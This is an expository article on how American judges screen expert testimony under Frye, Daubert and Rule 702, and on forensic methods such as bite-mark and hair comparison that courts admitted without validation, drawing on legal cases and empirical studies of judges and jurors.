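# Judicial gatekeeping of expert testimony and the forensic science failures it missed

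## Why courts rely on experts they cannot check

An expert witness is someone a court allows to give opinions because of specialized knowledge, training or experience. Other witnesses, called lay witnesses, may normally testify only to what they saw or heard. A neighbor may testify that she heard two shots, while a firearms examiner who was not there may give an opinion on which pistol fired them. Courts have used experts for centuries. In *Expert Evidence*, Saks (2023) reports that a court summoned surgeons in 1345 to say whether a wound was fresh, and names a 1620 case as perhaps the earliest in which an expert testified to a jury. The philosopher Susan Haack's *Trials & tribulations* (2003) cites an estimate that experts, mostly scientific ones, were testifying in about 70 percent of American cases by 1990.

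Before a jury in an American court hears an expert, the trial judge decides whether the testimony is reliable and relevant enough to admit. Lawyers call this duty gatekeeping, and judges carry it out under legal tests known as Frye, Daubert and Rule 702. This screening has often failed in forensic science, the application of science to legal questions. For decades, judges admitted bite-mark comparison, microscopic hair comparison and much of arson investigation before anyone had shown that the methods worked, and people went to prison on that evidence.

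### Hand's problem

A court calls an expert because the judge and jury lack knowledge that the case depends on. They need that same knowledge to tell a good expert from a bad one. Learned Hand, then a lawyer and later one of the best-known American judges, gave an early account of this problem in a 1901 *Harvard Law Review* article on the history and practice of expert testimony. He asked how a jury could choose between two statements that both rested on experience foreign to its own, when jurors needed an expert "just because they are incompetent for such a task."

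Hand wanted courts to use expert knowledge but objected to the way they had come to do it. Courts had once picked jurors who already knew the trade in question, or had asked skilled people to advise the court itself. By his time, skilled people usually appeared as witnesses before an ordinary jury, which he thought was an anomaly. In a passage that Saks quotes, he went further and said that only people with the specialized experience could make up a competent tribunal.

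His article was about juries, but judges face the same difficulty. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, describe the expert's role as a paradox for both, since judges are supposed to keep misleading testimony from the jury but may be no better at recognizing it. Haack's *An Epistemologist in the Bramble-Bush* finds essentially the same problem described in the writing of Supreme Court Justice Stephen Breyer, who worried more about the judge's task than the jury's.

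Hans (2025) argues in *Juries Judging Science* that judges and jurors need to understand only enough of the testimony to apply it to the facts, which is far less than the expert knows. She cites a trade secrets case, described by the legal sociologist Richard Lempert, in which complex chemistry appeared to confuse the jurors, yet all but one leaned toward a verdict that Lempert thought sensible. This argument is reasonable when the science is sound and the dispute is about something else. It helps much less when the open question is whether the expert's method works at all, which nobody answered for bite marks.

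### Who decides what

States run their own courts, prosecute most ordinary crime and write their own rules of evidence. Federal courts try federal crimes and follow the Federal Rules of Evidence. Many states have adopted similar rules, so federal rulings on expert testimony influence state courts but do not always bind them.

In both systems the judge settles questions of law and the jury, if there is one, decides what happened. The judge therefore decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear it, and the jury decides its weight, meaning how much it counts. The party that offers the evidence, called its proponent, must persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the legal test for admissibility. This burden of proof is much lighter than the prosecution's burden of proving guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. According to the National Academies'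 *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in a reference manual for federal judges, the proponent has to show that the expert reached the conclusion by sound and reliable means, but not that the conclusion is correct.

Precedent means following earlier decisions, which bind a court when they come from a higher court in the same system. In a plea bargain, the defendant pleads guilty in return for a lesser charge or a lighter sentence, and there is no trial. Most criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so in most of them no jury weighs the forensic evidence.

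### One cartridge case, from the scene to the appeal

Suppose someone shoots a shopkeeper and the police find a spent cartridge case on the floor. Two weeks later, they find a pistol in a suspect's car. In an ordinary case like this, the forensic claim is that the pistol fired the cartridge.

A police technician photographs the cartridge case, seals it in a bag and starts a log of everyone who handles it, which lawyers call the chain of custody. Anyone who reads the log could stop a bad claim by noticing a gap or a wrong label, which requires knowledge of procedure but hardly any science. The situation is different when officers do the testing themselves. Morgan (2023) studied 732 wrongful convictions that the National Registry of Exonerations had linked to false or misleading forensic evidence. These cases included 130 errors in identifying seized drugs. According to the National Institute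 of Justice's *The Impact of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (2023), 129 of the errors came from test kits that police used in the field, and one came from a laboratory.

A laboratory examiner fires the pistol, collects the new cartridge case and compares its marks under a microscope with those on the case in evidence. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (Koehler, 2018) calls such judgments subjective, meaning only that a person rather than a machine decides which marks to look at and whether they agree well enough. In many laboratories a second examiner repeats the comparison and could catch a colleague's mistake. To catch a fault in the method, the second examiner would need to know how often trained people get such comparisons wrong. Examiners don't learn this even from long practice, because nobody tells them the true answer in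 casework.

The examiner writes in the report that the suspect's pistol fired the cartridge. A laboratory supervisor could question the wording, and the prosecutor could decline to rely on it, but each would need to know whether the marks identify one pistol or only its make. Prosecutors seldom have scientific training, and they have a case to win. Morgan found that investigators and prosecutors sometimes caused errors themselves, for instance by ignoring forensic results that pointed away from the suspect.

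Since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Constitution has required the prosecution to give the defense the evidence it holds that favors the defendant. Rules of procedure generally entitle the defense to the laboratory report too. The defense lawyer can then ask for the examiner's notes and hire another examiner, but only if she has money, some reason to suspect a problem, and an independent specialist to hire. Saks points out that when one side has nearly all the experts, the situation is worse but looks better because nobody disagrees. Many cases end in a plea bargain at this stage. A defendant who knows he never fired the pistol may still take the offer if his lawyer expects the jury to believe the examiner.

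If the case goes on, the defense can ask the judge to exclude the testimony at an admissibility hearing. The National Academies chapter explains that under the federal rules, the judge need not make findings about an expert's reliability unless a party objects, so if the defense lawyer sees nothing wrong, the judge may never review it. After an objection, the judge must decide whether the method is reliable and whether the examiner applied it reliably to this cartridge case. A judge who cannot assess either point may appoint an independent expert or look at what earlier courts did.

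Relying on earlier rulings to decide whether a method works is tempting but often goes badly. In 1999 the Kentucky Supreme Court upheld microscopic hair comparison based on five earlier Kentucky decisions. It assumed that the evidence must have passed the Frye general acceptance test, since otherwise the earlier courts would have excluded it. Saks reports that none of the five decisions, which dated from the 1950s and 1970s, analyzed admissibility, and that no Kentucky court cited Frye until 1983. Koehler finds that trial courts commonly admitted bite mark evidence because other courts had. Following precedent makes sense for questions of law, where like cases should be decided alike, but repeated rulings add no evidence that a method works unless someone has re-examined it.

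At trial, a firearms examiner takes an oath, describes years of training and tells the jury that a particular pistol fired the cartridge. If the testimony goes beyond the examiner's written report, the prosecutor can correct it or the defense can object, but either has only seconds to notice. Some federal appeals courts tell trial judges not to declare a witness an expert in front of the jury, because jurors may take the word as the court's endorsement.

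The defense lawyer cross-examines the forensic examiner and may call her own expert. She needs to know which question matters, such as whether anyone has tested examiners on cartridge cases from several pistols of the same make. Otherwise she can ask about fees and credentials, which leaves the jury to judge the witness's manner. Saks calls this reliance on credibility "more of an illusion than a solution." A rival expert may not settle the matter either. Saks cites an experiment in which Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 experts to review the same case files, randomly assigning each expert to one side. Without any prompting, the experts' opinions tilted toward the side that had hired them.

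Jurors can still disbelieve the examiner, but they would have to know that such testimony can be wrong, and most people arrive thinking otherwise. Koehler gave 322 jury-eligible Americans three false statements about forensic science. One was that data from scientific tests provide a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods that courts have admitted. More than four in five people accepted each statement, and 64 percent accepted all three. In another survey he cites, the median estimate of an examiner's chance of error ranged from one in 100,000 for document examination to one in 10 million for DNA.

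Research on juries offers evidence that their verdicts are not capricious. Hans reviews studies in which trial judges recorded the verdict they would have given. In the best known of these, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966), judge and jury agreed in 78 percent of criminal trials. She also reports that the strength of the evidence is the best predictor of verdicts. But these findings are weak evidence that juries can detect a false forensic claim, because judge and jury hear the same examiner, and a confident match makes a weak case look strong to both. Hans warns that agreement does not guarantee a correct verdict, particularly where the science is complex.

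A convicted defendant can ask a higher court to review the trial. The appeal judges work from the written record and ordinarily hear no new witnesses. In the federal courts, according to the National Academies chapter, they decide for themselves whether the trial judge used the correct legal framework, but they overturn the ruling on the expert only for an abuse of discretion. A mistaken ruling can therefore survive if it was within the range of reasonable rulings. The appeal judges also need the scientific knowledge the trial judge needed, and if the defense never questioned the science at trial, the record will contain nothing they can learn it from.

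### Four kinds of failure

The claim about the pistol could be false, or unsupported, for any of four reasons.

- The method may be invalid, so that even an examiner who follows it perfectly cannot reliably tell one pistol's marks from another's.
- The method may be valid but badly applied, as when the examiner mixes up two samples or misreads the marks.
- The examiner may do sound work and then state the conclusion too strongly, naming one pistol when the marks show only the make.
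- The examiner may invent the result, reporting a comparison that never took place, which forensic scientists call dry-labbing.

An honest expert can still rely on an invalid method. Saks calls it "sincere nonsense" when a whole field believes something false. His examples include a doctor who gave a court a scientific account of bewitchment in 1665 and arson investigators who relied for decades on signs that could not distinguish deliberate fires from accidental ones. An individual examiner cannot fix this kind of error by being more careful, and a second expert from the same field will usually repeat it.

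Morgan's cases suggest that different forensic disciplines go wrong in different ways. According to the National Institute of Justice's summary, almost all the fingerprint errors involved fraud or uncertified examiners who clearly violated basic standards. Most of the testimony errors in hair comparison conformed to the standards of the time, which allowed experts to overstate their conclusions. Of 44 bite-mark examinations, 73 percent contained a wrong identification or classification. These figures are not error rates for ordinary casework, because Morgan started with overturned convictions that the registry had already linked to forensic evidence. In an earlier analysis of the registry's data, Samuel Gross and Michael Shaffer found clear examples of mistakes, invalid techniques and fraud, but also cases in which they could not tell one from another.

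Who can catch a failure depends on what kind it is. Rule 702 directs a federal judge to examine an expert's method and its application, and a 2023 amendment drew attention to overstated conclusions. An invented result can get past all of these inquiries because a false report of a sound test reads like a true one. To expose it, someone has to check the laboratory's records or retest the sample, and checking the records may require no knowledge of firearms.

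## The legal tests for admitting expert testimony

American judges use one of two main tests to decide whether a jury may hear an expert. Under Frye, the older test, the judge asks whether the expert's field generally accepts the technique. Under Daubert, the judge asks whether the technique is reliable, and the field's acceptance is only one factor. Federal courts apply Daubert through Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and most states have adopted something similar. A few large states have kept Frye.

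### Frye and the field that must accept a technique

Before his murder trial, James Frye took a lie-detection test based on his blood pressure. *Frye's Backstory* (2014), an article in a journal of psychiatry and law, tells the story of William Moulton Marston, the psychologist behind the device. The theory was that lying, unlike telling the truth, takes effort, and that this effort raises systolic pressure, the peak pressure when the heart beats. A truthful but nervous person's pressure would start high and then fall, while a liar's would rise as the examination went on. The trial judge refused to let the scientist who ran the test testify and turned down an offer to repeat it in front of the jury.

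The jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder, and he appealed on this point alone. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia upheld the conviction in a very short opinion that cited no earlier case. The judges accepted that courts should be liberal in admitting testimony based on a recognized scientific principle, but wrote that the principle must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs."

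The proponent of the testimony names the technique and its field, then uses witnesses, publications or earlier rulings to show that the field accepts it. The judge needs to decide only whether experts in that field consider the technique sound, not whether it is. If the field accepts the technique, the jury hears the expert and considers any remaining criticism when deciding how much weight to give the testimony. Otherwise the judge excludes the testimony, however good the expert's own data.

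The opinion did not say how many people have to accept a technique or how a judge should pick the field. The court looked to "physiological and psychological authorities" rather than to people who gave deception tests for a living. The choice of field can decide the case, because a judge who counts only the people who practice a technique is more or less asking them to vouch for themselves. Forensic dentists who compare bite marks will usually accept bite-mark comparison, since those who doubt it have little reason to take up the work. Statisticians and research scientists may disagree.

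### What Daubert changed

Frye was the dominant test for new scientific evidence for seventy years. A case about Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, ended its use in federal courts. Two children with serious birth defects, Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller, sued the manufacturer with their parents. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations in fetuses. The families answered with eight experts, who relied on test-tube and animal studies, the drug's chemical structure, and new calculations from the data in the published human studies.

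The trial judge excluded the families' evidence and ended the case without a trial. An appeals court agreed, partly because nobody had published or peer-reviewed the recalculations, which it described as "generated solely for use in litigation."

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that *Frye*'s general acceptance test no longer applied in federal trials. The Federal Rules of Evidence had come into force long after *Frye*, and Rule 702 did not mention general acceptance. The Court instead relied on the rule's wording to require that an expert testify to "scientific knowledge," which it took to mean conclusions reached by scientific methods and supported by good grounds. The testimony also had to help the jury with a question in the case, a requirement known as fit. The Court's example was an expert on the phases of the moon, who could help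 a jury decide whether a night was dark but not whether a full moon had made someone behave irrationally.

Under Daubert, the proponent must show that the expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and that it properly applies to the facts. The Court offered five considerations but said they were not a checklist.

- Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so? The Court expected this to be a key question in most cases.
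- Has it gone through peer review and publication? Review makes it likelier that somebody will notice a flaw, but the Court accepted that sound work may be too new or too narrow to publish.
- What is its known or potential rate of error? The Court named no rate that would be too high.
- Do standards control how people carry it out, and does anyone maintain them?
- Does the relevant scientific community accept it? Wide acceptance counts in its favor, and a known technique with very little support deserves suspicion.

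The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the Bendectin experts could testify, and the appeals court excluded them again in 1995.

Both sides in an admissibility dispute can quote the opinion. Lawyers offering the testimony can cite the "liberal thrust" of the federal rules, the Court's description of the inquiry as flexible, and its statement that cross-examination and opposing evidence are the proper answer to "shaky but admissible evidence." Their opponents can cite the judge's duty to ensure reliability and a footnote requiring the proponent to show by a preponderance of the evidence that the testimony is more likely than not reliable. The Court also accepted that gatekeeping would sometimes keep real discoveries from juries, because courts have to settle disputes without waiting for science to correct itself.

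Chief Justice William Rehnquist, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed that Frye no longer governed but objected to the majority's general advice. He wrote that he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on "falsifiability," and suspected that some trial judges would not either. He did not think Rule 702 required judges to become "amateur scientists."

### Joiner and Kumho

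Two later decisions settled how appeals courts should review these rulings and which experts the test covers. Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia, had worked for years with his hands in transformer fluid, some of which contained toxic chemicals called PCBs. He developed lung cancer, and he had also smoked for about eight years. His experts said that PCBs had helped cause the cancer, but the trial judge excluded their testimony. The appeals court reviewed the exclusion with special strictness, reasoning that the federal rules favor admission, and reversed it.

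In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that appeals courts must apply the same abuse-of-discretion standard to rulings that admit expert testimony and rulings that exclude it. Justice Stevens pointed out in a separate opinion that the Court had not held that admitting Joiner's experts would have been wrong. Two trial judges can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same testimony, and both rulings may be upheld on appeal. This means an appeals court can uphold a ruling on a forensic method without deciding whether the method works.

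The Court also examined the studies Joiner's experts had relied on. In the animal studies, researchers had injected massive doses of PCBs into infant mice, which developed a different kind of cancer from his. Of four studies of people, two did not link the extra lung cancer deaths to PCBs, one did not mention PCBs, and one involved people who had also swallowed toxic rice oil. Joiner's lawyers argued that Daubert required judges to evaluate an expert's method, not the conclusions. The Court answered that methods and conclusions are not entirely separate, and that a judge may find "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered."

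Stevens thought this contradicted Daubert. Joiner's experts had weighed all the studies together, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks, while the trial judge had rejected the studies one at a time. His objection is fair, since several weak studies can add up to a reasonable case. But a judge who never looked at conclusions would have to admit any opinion from an expert who started with respectable data. In forensic testimony, the gap is often between a finding that two items look alike and a claim that they share a source, and Joiner lets a judge exclude the claim because of that gap.

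The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) arose from a fatal crash after a minivan's tire blew out. The family's expert, Dennis Carlson, blamed a defect in the tire. He reasoned that misuse, such as driving on an underinflated tire, leaves four physical signs, and that a defect is the likely cause if an inspector finds fewer than two of them. This tire was bald in places, had two badly repaired punctures and showed traces of all four signs, which Carlson dismissed as insignificant. He couldn't tell from the wear whether it had traveled 10,000 miles or 50,000. The trial judge excluded his testimony. The appeals court reversed, holding that *Daubert* covered only scientific testimony, not opinions based on skill or experience.

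The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge and extended gatekeeping to every kind of expert. In court, a witness must use "the same level of intellectual rigor that characterizes the practice of an expert" in the field. A firearms or hair examiner therefore can't escape review by calling the work a skill. But the Court held that judges may choose which Daubert factors to apply, so a judge can skip the error rate, which would matter most for a comparison made by eye. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in a concurrence that ignoring a factor could sometimes be an abuse of discretion.

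Comparing experts with their own colleagues is a weak safeguard if the whole field lacks rigor. The Court recognized this problem with general acceptance, which it said proves nothing when the discipline itself is unreliable, as with astrology. A judge who took that point seriously would ask for evidence from outside the field before admitting bite-mark testimony.

### Rule 702 and the problem of weight

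When the Court decided Daubert, Rule 702 was a single sentence that let a qualified expert testify if specialized knowledge would help the jury. Rulemakers amended it in 2000 in response to Daubert and the cases that followed, as the committee note in the U.S. Code (2023) explains. Since then the proponent has had to show four things about the testimony of a qualified expert:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact.
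2. The testimony rests on enough facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The expert has applied them reliably to the case.

Many federal courts did not enforce the second and fourth requirements. They held that thin data or a badly applied method affected only the weight of the testimony, and left both to the jury. Suppose an engineer blames a fire on a faulty heater after examining half of the debris. A judge who took this view would admit the opinion and let the other side ask about the unexamined half on cross-examination. The rule requires the judge to decide first whether half was enough. Leaving that decision to jurors raises the problem that Hand described.

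*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024) describes how the rule came to change again. Daniel Capra is a law professor who has served since 1996 as reporter to the committee that proposes changes to the evidence rules. He thinks courts went on misreading Rule 702 partly because "there is language in Daubert for everyone." The standard of proof was also hard to find, because neither the 2000 rule nor Rule 104(a), the general rule on a judge's preliminary decisions, stated it. Lawyers had to look in committee notes or in a footnote to Daubert that cited an earlier case.

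The committee at first hesitated to write the standard into one rule, because it already applied to nearly all the rules and lawyers might argue that it no longer applied to the others, but it decided to do so. Its published draft used the phrase "preponderance of the evidence" and drew more than 500 comments, many of them critical ones from plaintiffs' lawyers. According to Bloomberg Law's *'More Likely Than Not,' New Rule 702 Nearing Approval*, the committee then changed the phrase to "more likely than not." The two phrases mean the same thing. Capra found the criticism useful because many of the letters complained that the amendment would end a presumption in favor of expert testimony, and no such presumption had ever existed.

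The amendment took effect on December 1, 2023. The proponent must now demonstrate "to the court" that the testimony more likely than not meets all four requirements. The fourth requirement used to be that the expert had applied the methods reliably, and it is now that the expert's opinion "reflects a reliable application" of them. The committee made this change so that judges would exclude opinions that go further than the method allows, and in its note on the amendment it singled out forensic experts who claim certainty.

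### The forensic rule that the committee rejected

The process that led to the 2023 amendment began with forensic science. In 2016 Eric Lander, a leader of a forensic science review by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, telephoned Capra. He asked whether the evidence committee could set standards for forensic testimony in a note, perhaps after changing a comma in Rule 702 as an excuse. Capra told him that it could not, but the council's report persuaded him that something had to be done. With Lander's help he drafted a separate rule, numbered 707. In addition to satisfying Rule 702, the proponent of a forensic examination would have had to prove three things:

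- Empirical studies, done under conditions suited to the method's intended use, show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate.
- The examiner has demonstrated proficiency in empirical tests and applied the method reliably in this case.
- The examiner states accurately, on the basis of adequate data, what a similarity or match means.

The first requirement would have made the biggest difference. A judge applying Daubert may admit a technique that nobody has properly tested if other factors seem to favor it. The draft would have required studies before any testimony was admitted, and bite-mark comparison could not have met that condition.

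Capra reports three reasons for the committee's refusal. The draft overlapped with Rule 702, and members expected that judges who couldn't tell the two apart would fall back on the older rule. The draft also did not define "forensic," so it was unclear whether it covered arson investigation as well as fingerprints and shoeprints. Finally, members asked why forensic science should have its own rule when courts also admitted questionable experts in other fields, such as human factors.

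A definition could have solved the second of these, it seems. The third is weaker than it sounds, because there is good reason to treat testimony that can send people to prison differently. Capra suggests that appearances mattered, since forensic examiners and the Justice Department both had an interest in the existing practice. He notes that only one amendment to the evidence rules since 1996 had passed over the department's objection. The committee later gave the number 707 to a different proposal, on the output of AI and other machines.

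### How appeals courts have read the amendment

Much of the commentary on the 2023 wording comes from lawyers who defend companies in civil suits and wanted judges to exclude more experts. *Amended Rule 702 in 2025* (Mickus, 2025) is a useful guide to the rulings, but Lee Mickus is one of these lawyers and co-chairs an advocacy group's Rule 702 committee. The decisions he quotes do show a change. In *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), the full Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, threw out a verdict of more than $20 million because the trial judge had not checked whether the facts supported the expert's opinion. In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), the Ninth Circuit explained that its earlier references to a "liberal thrust" did not create a presumption of admission.

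Since 1988, the Eighth Circuit had repeatedly said that the factual basis of an expert's opinion generally affects its credibility rather than its admissibility. In *Sprafka v. Medical Device Business Services* (2025), the court accepted that a judge may exclude an opinion that lacks a factual basis. It did not overrule the earlier cases, so lawyers can still cite them.

The Fourth Circuit took the opposite approach in *Sommerville v. Union Carbide* (2025). It held, by two votes to one, that the trial court had abused its discretion by excluding an expert over the factual basis of his opinion, which the majority treated as a matter of weight rather than admissibility. *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26* (Mickus, Gray and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court declined to rehear the case. It also quotes the majority's narrower explanation that a judge may still exclude an opinion that lacks support,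 but not merely because the judge would have chosen different data. That distinction is sensible, but district judges in Maryland and South Carolina soon cited the decision for the broader idea that an expert's factual basis is for the jury to assess.

Two decisions from January 2026 show that the question is still open. In *Barry v. DePuy Synthes*, a Federal Circuit panel reversed a trial judge who had excluded two experts, and treated the flaws in their testimony as matters for cross-examination. The dissenting judge relied on *EcoFactor*. In *Hillman v. Toro*, a suit over a lawnmower, the Seventh Circuit upheld most of the exclusions but reversed the exclusion of one opinion about the brakes, after finding enough support for it in industry publications and in mowers already on sale.

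Mickus and colleagues count ten federal appeals courts as arguably applying the amendment as its drafters intended. The count is generous, since it includes the Fourth Circuit and the Federal Circuit. Only two of the appeals they discuss were criminal. In one, *United States v. Jackasal* (2025), the defendant argued that the trial judge had considered only whether the expert's method was generally accepted before letting the expert identify a substance as fentanyl. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the ruling and added that the defendant had given no reason to doubt the method.

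### Where the two tests diverge

A hypothetical technique shows how much can depend on the choice between Frye and Daubert. Suppose examiners claim they can match a scratch on a car door to the particular zipper that made it. Two engineers developed the method last year and tested it on 1,000 non-matching pairs of scratches and zippers. Examiners who did not know the answers wrongly declared ten matches, a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The engineers have published their results, but only two laboratories use the method.

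If engineers have tested a new technique, measured its errors and published the results, a judge applying the Daubert standard could admit testimony based on it. Under the Frye test, which requires general acceptance in the field, a judge would probably exclude the same testimony if most of the field had never tried the technique.

The same technique could have a different history, in which two hundred examiners have used it for thirty years. They have an association, a certificate and a journal of case reports, but nobody has tested whether their conclusions are correct. Under Frye, a judge who treats zipper examiners as the relevant field would admit the testimony, while one who looks to materials scientists may well exclude it. Under Daubert it ought to be excluded, because the error rate is unknown and long use doesn't substitute for testing. But a judge who relies on Daubert's more lenient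 passages could call it shaky but admissible, and Joiner would make that ruling hard to overturn. Most of the older forensic comparison methods had a history closer to this one.

California, New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington still use Frye or a close variant. Florida stopped using Frye in 2019. California judges also screen expert testimony for speculation under a 2012 ruling by the state's supreme court, so the Frye label can mislead. Amendments to the federal rule do not bind any of these states.

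In *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (2005), Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon tested whether a state's choice between the two standards had a practical effect. A company sued in state court by someone from another state can often move the case to federal court, where Daubert applies. If companies expected Daubert to be harder on plaintiffs' experts, they should have moved cases more often from Frye states, and less often once a state adopted Daubert. Cheng and Yoon compared Connecticut, which had switched to Daubert in 1997, with New York, which had kept Frye, and then looked at a wider group of states. They found no significant effect. They suggested that Daubert had mattered mainly by making judges more alert to bad science, whichever test they formally applied.

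The study measured what defense lawyers did rather than what judges admitted, and lawyers also choose courts for their juries and speed. It covered only civil injury suits. A defendant in an ordinary state prosecution has no such choice of court, so the findings provide little evidence about whether Daubert would have kept out the forensic testimony that Frye courts admitted.

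## How well judges understand the scientific criteria

Judges can't use the Daubert factors without some knowledge of statistics and of how scientists test claims, and few of them studied either before becoming lawyers. In *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy* (2025), David Faigman, a law school dean, cites admissions data showing that science, technology, engineering and mathematics majors made up only 6.6 percent of applicants to American law schools in 2023. He thinks judges are often the right people to decide scientific questions but calls them "profoundly unqualified" for the task. Some judges agree. When *Daubert* returned to the appeals court in 1995, Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that he and his colleagues were "certainly no match for any of the witnesses" whose testimony they had to review.

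### What a judge has to grasp

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. "No two pistols of this make leave the same marks" is falsifiable, because someone could find two that do. An examiner who attributes every agreement between marks to a common source, and every difference to dirt or wear, is making a claim that no observation could contradict.

Even horoscopes make falsifiable predictions, so a judge also needs to know whether anyone has tested a claim and whether it passed. *Federal Philosophy of Science* (Haack, 2010) describes a court that overlooked the test results. In *United States v. Bonds*, decided shortly after *Daubert*, the defendants offered evidence that the FBI laboratory's DNA identifications were unreliable. The court reasoned that by attacking how the laboratory had tested its methods, the defendants had conceded that the methods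 could be tested, and it treated this as a reason to admit the DNA evidence.

To interpret an error rate, a judge has to know which comparisons are in the denominator. Suppose researchers give firearms examiners 200 pairs of cartridge cases. In 100 pairs, both cases came from the same pistol, and in the other 100 they came from different pistols. The examiners miss two of the true matches and wrongly declare four matches among the different-pistol pairs. Their overall error rate is six in 200, or 3 percent, but their false-positive rate is four in 100, or 4 percent, because it includes only the different-pistol pairs.

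The chance that a declared match is wrong also depends on how often the police submit the wrong pistol, so neither figure gives that chance. If 900 of 1,000 real comparisons involved the wrong pistol, examiners with the same rates would declare 98 correct matches and 36 false ones, so more than a quarter of their matches would be wrong. An expert could truthfully report an error rate of 3 percent, and a judge could easily take that to mean the match was 97 percent certain. Even a well-understood rate describes a group of examiners under test conditions. Faigman argues that nearly all scientific evidence involves the difficulty of drawing a conclusion about one case from findings about groups.

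Peer review can mean the check before publication, when a journal editor usually asks a few specialists whether a paper is worth printing. These reviewers read the paper but rarely repeat the work or go through the raw data. Peer review can also mean the scrutiny after publication, when other scientists try to use or reproduce the results. Surviving that scrutiny is much better evidence, but it takes years and leaves no formal record that a lawyer can show a judge. Some journals barely review papers at all, which is one reason the law review article *Predatory Journals, Retractions, and Manipulation* warns courts about relying on peer review. In a small forensic field, the reviewers may also share the author's untested assumptions.

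Judges who understand the scientific criteria can still face what Peruzzi and Cevolani (2024) call a "gatekeeper's dilemma," illustrated with two cases about economists. If judges ask only whether a method is reliable, they are likely to admit experts who misapply good methods. If they also ask whether the method suits the case, they will find that many fields lack clear, widely accepted rules for answering. Rule 702 requires federal judges to ask the second question.

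### Popper and Hempel in the Daubert opinion

Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote the majority opinion in *Daubert*, took falsifiability from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper held that no amount of favorable evidence can show a general claim to be true, or even probable, although a single counterexample can refute it. He called a claim that had survived testing "corroborated," but insisted that the term described only its past tests and implied "nothing whatever about future performance, or about the 'reliability' of a theory." In the same passage, Blackmun quoted the philosopher Carl Hempel, who thought evidence could support a claim as well as refute it.

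Haack (2005), in *Trial and error*, objects that the Court combined two "incompatible philosophies of science." In a later article, she calls it "downright bizarre" to consult Popper about whether testimony is reliable, since he denied that anyone could show a scientific claim to be reliable. She traces the mistake partly to briefs filed in the case, several of which treated surviving repeated tests as a reason to accept a claim. Blackmun also quoted a 1992 article by the law professor Michael Green, who had cited an earlier article by Faigman that made the same mistake. Haack suspected that Green had relied on Faigman instead of reading Popper, but when she wrote to ask him in 2009, he replied that it was too long ago to remember.

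Chief Justice Rehnquist suspected that some trial judges would be as puzzled by falsifiability as he was, and Haack thinks rulings such as *Bonds* proved him right. But this confusion probably did less damage than she suggests. Judges often cite authorities to show they have not made an idea up, and a trial judge can ask whether anyone has tested bite-mark comparison without choosing between Popper and Hempel. Haack herself concludes that the federal courts' usual misreading of Popper is closer to the truth than what Popper believed.

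Her other criticism, which matters more for forensic science, is that the Court treated "scientific" and "reliable" as almost the same thing, although some science is unreliable and plenty of reliable knowledge isn't science. Equating the two makes it easier to argue that a method deserves less scrutiny if it is not fully scientific. Koehler reports that prosecutors made this argument after the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology criticized forensic comparison methods in 2016. The president of the National District Attorneys Association wrote to President Obama that the methods were partly "technical" or "specialized" knowledge and so did not have to meet *Daubert*'s standard of scientific validity. But *Kumho* had extended gatekeeping to such knowledge 17 years earlier, and a false match does the same harm whether or not the method is called scientific.

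### How judges did when researchers tested them

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a stratified random sample of 400 state court judges. Starting with a structured telephone interview, the researchers asked what the judges thought of the Daubert criteria, whether they understood what the criteria meant scientifically, and how they might apply them. Although the judges strongly supported their role as gatekeepers, only 5 percent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4 percent showed a clear understanding of error rate.

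Some of the other 95 percent may have partly understood the idea. The judges were also answering an interviewer, without the briefs and witnesses that would help them decide a case. Some worked in Frye states, where they had less reason to learn what an error rate was.

Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, got around the problem of vocabulary by giving judges research to evaluate. The judges, some of whom had scientific training, read a description of a psychologist's study. One version was sound, and the others contained a planted flaw:

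- The study had no control group, meaning a comparable group that did not get the treatment.
- It had a confound, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result.
- The experimenter's expectations could have influenced what the participants did.

The researchers also varied whether the study had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Seventeen percent of the judges said they would admit the evidence, and neither the study's validity nor its publication affected their decisions. A low admission rate does not show good gatekeeping if judges admit sound and flawed research equally often.

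Scientific training helped a little. Trained judges rated the valid study higher than untrained judges did, and the study with the confound lower. But training made no difference to how judges rated the study without a control group or the one open to experimenter bias. The judges' decisions were also correlated with how well they thought jurors could evaluate scientific evidence, and how well they thought cross-examination and opposing experts would expose its flaws.

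Judges who miss these flaws are probably too optimistic if they count on jurors to catch them. In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias* (2008), McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez gave 248 jury-eligible people a case summary that included similar research. Participants gave lower ratings when the control group was missing, but not when the study had a confound or was open to experimenter bias.

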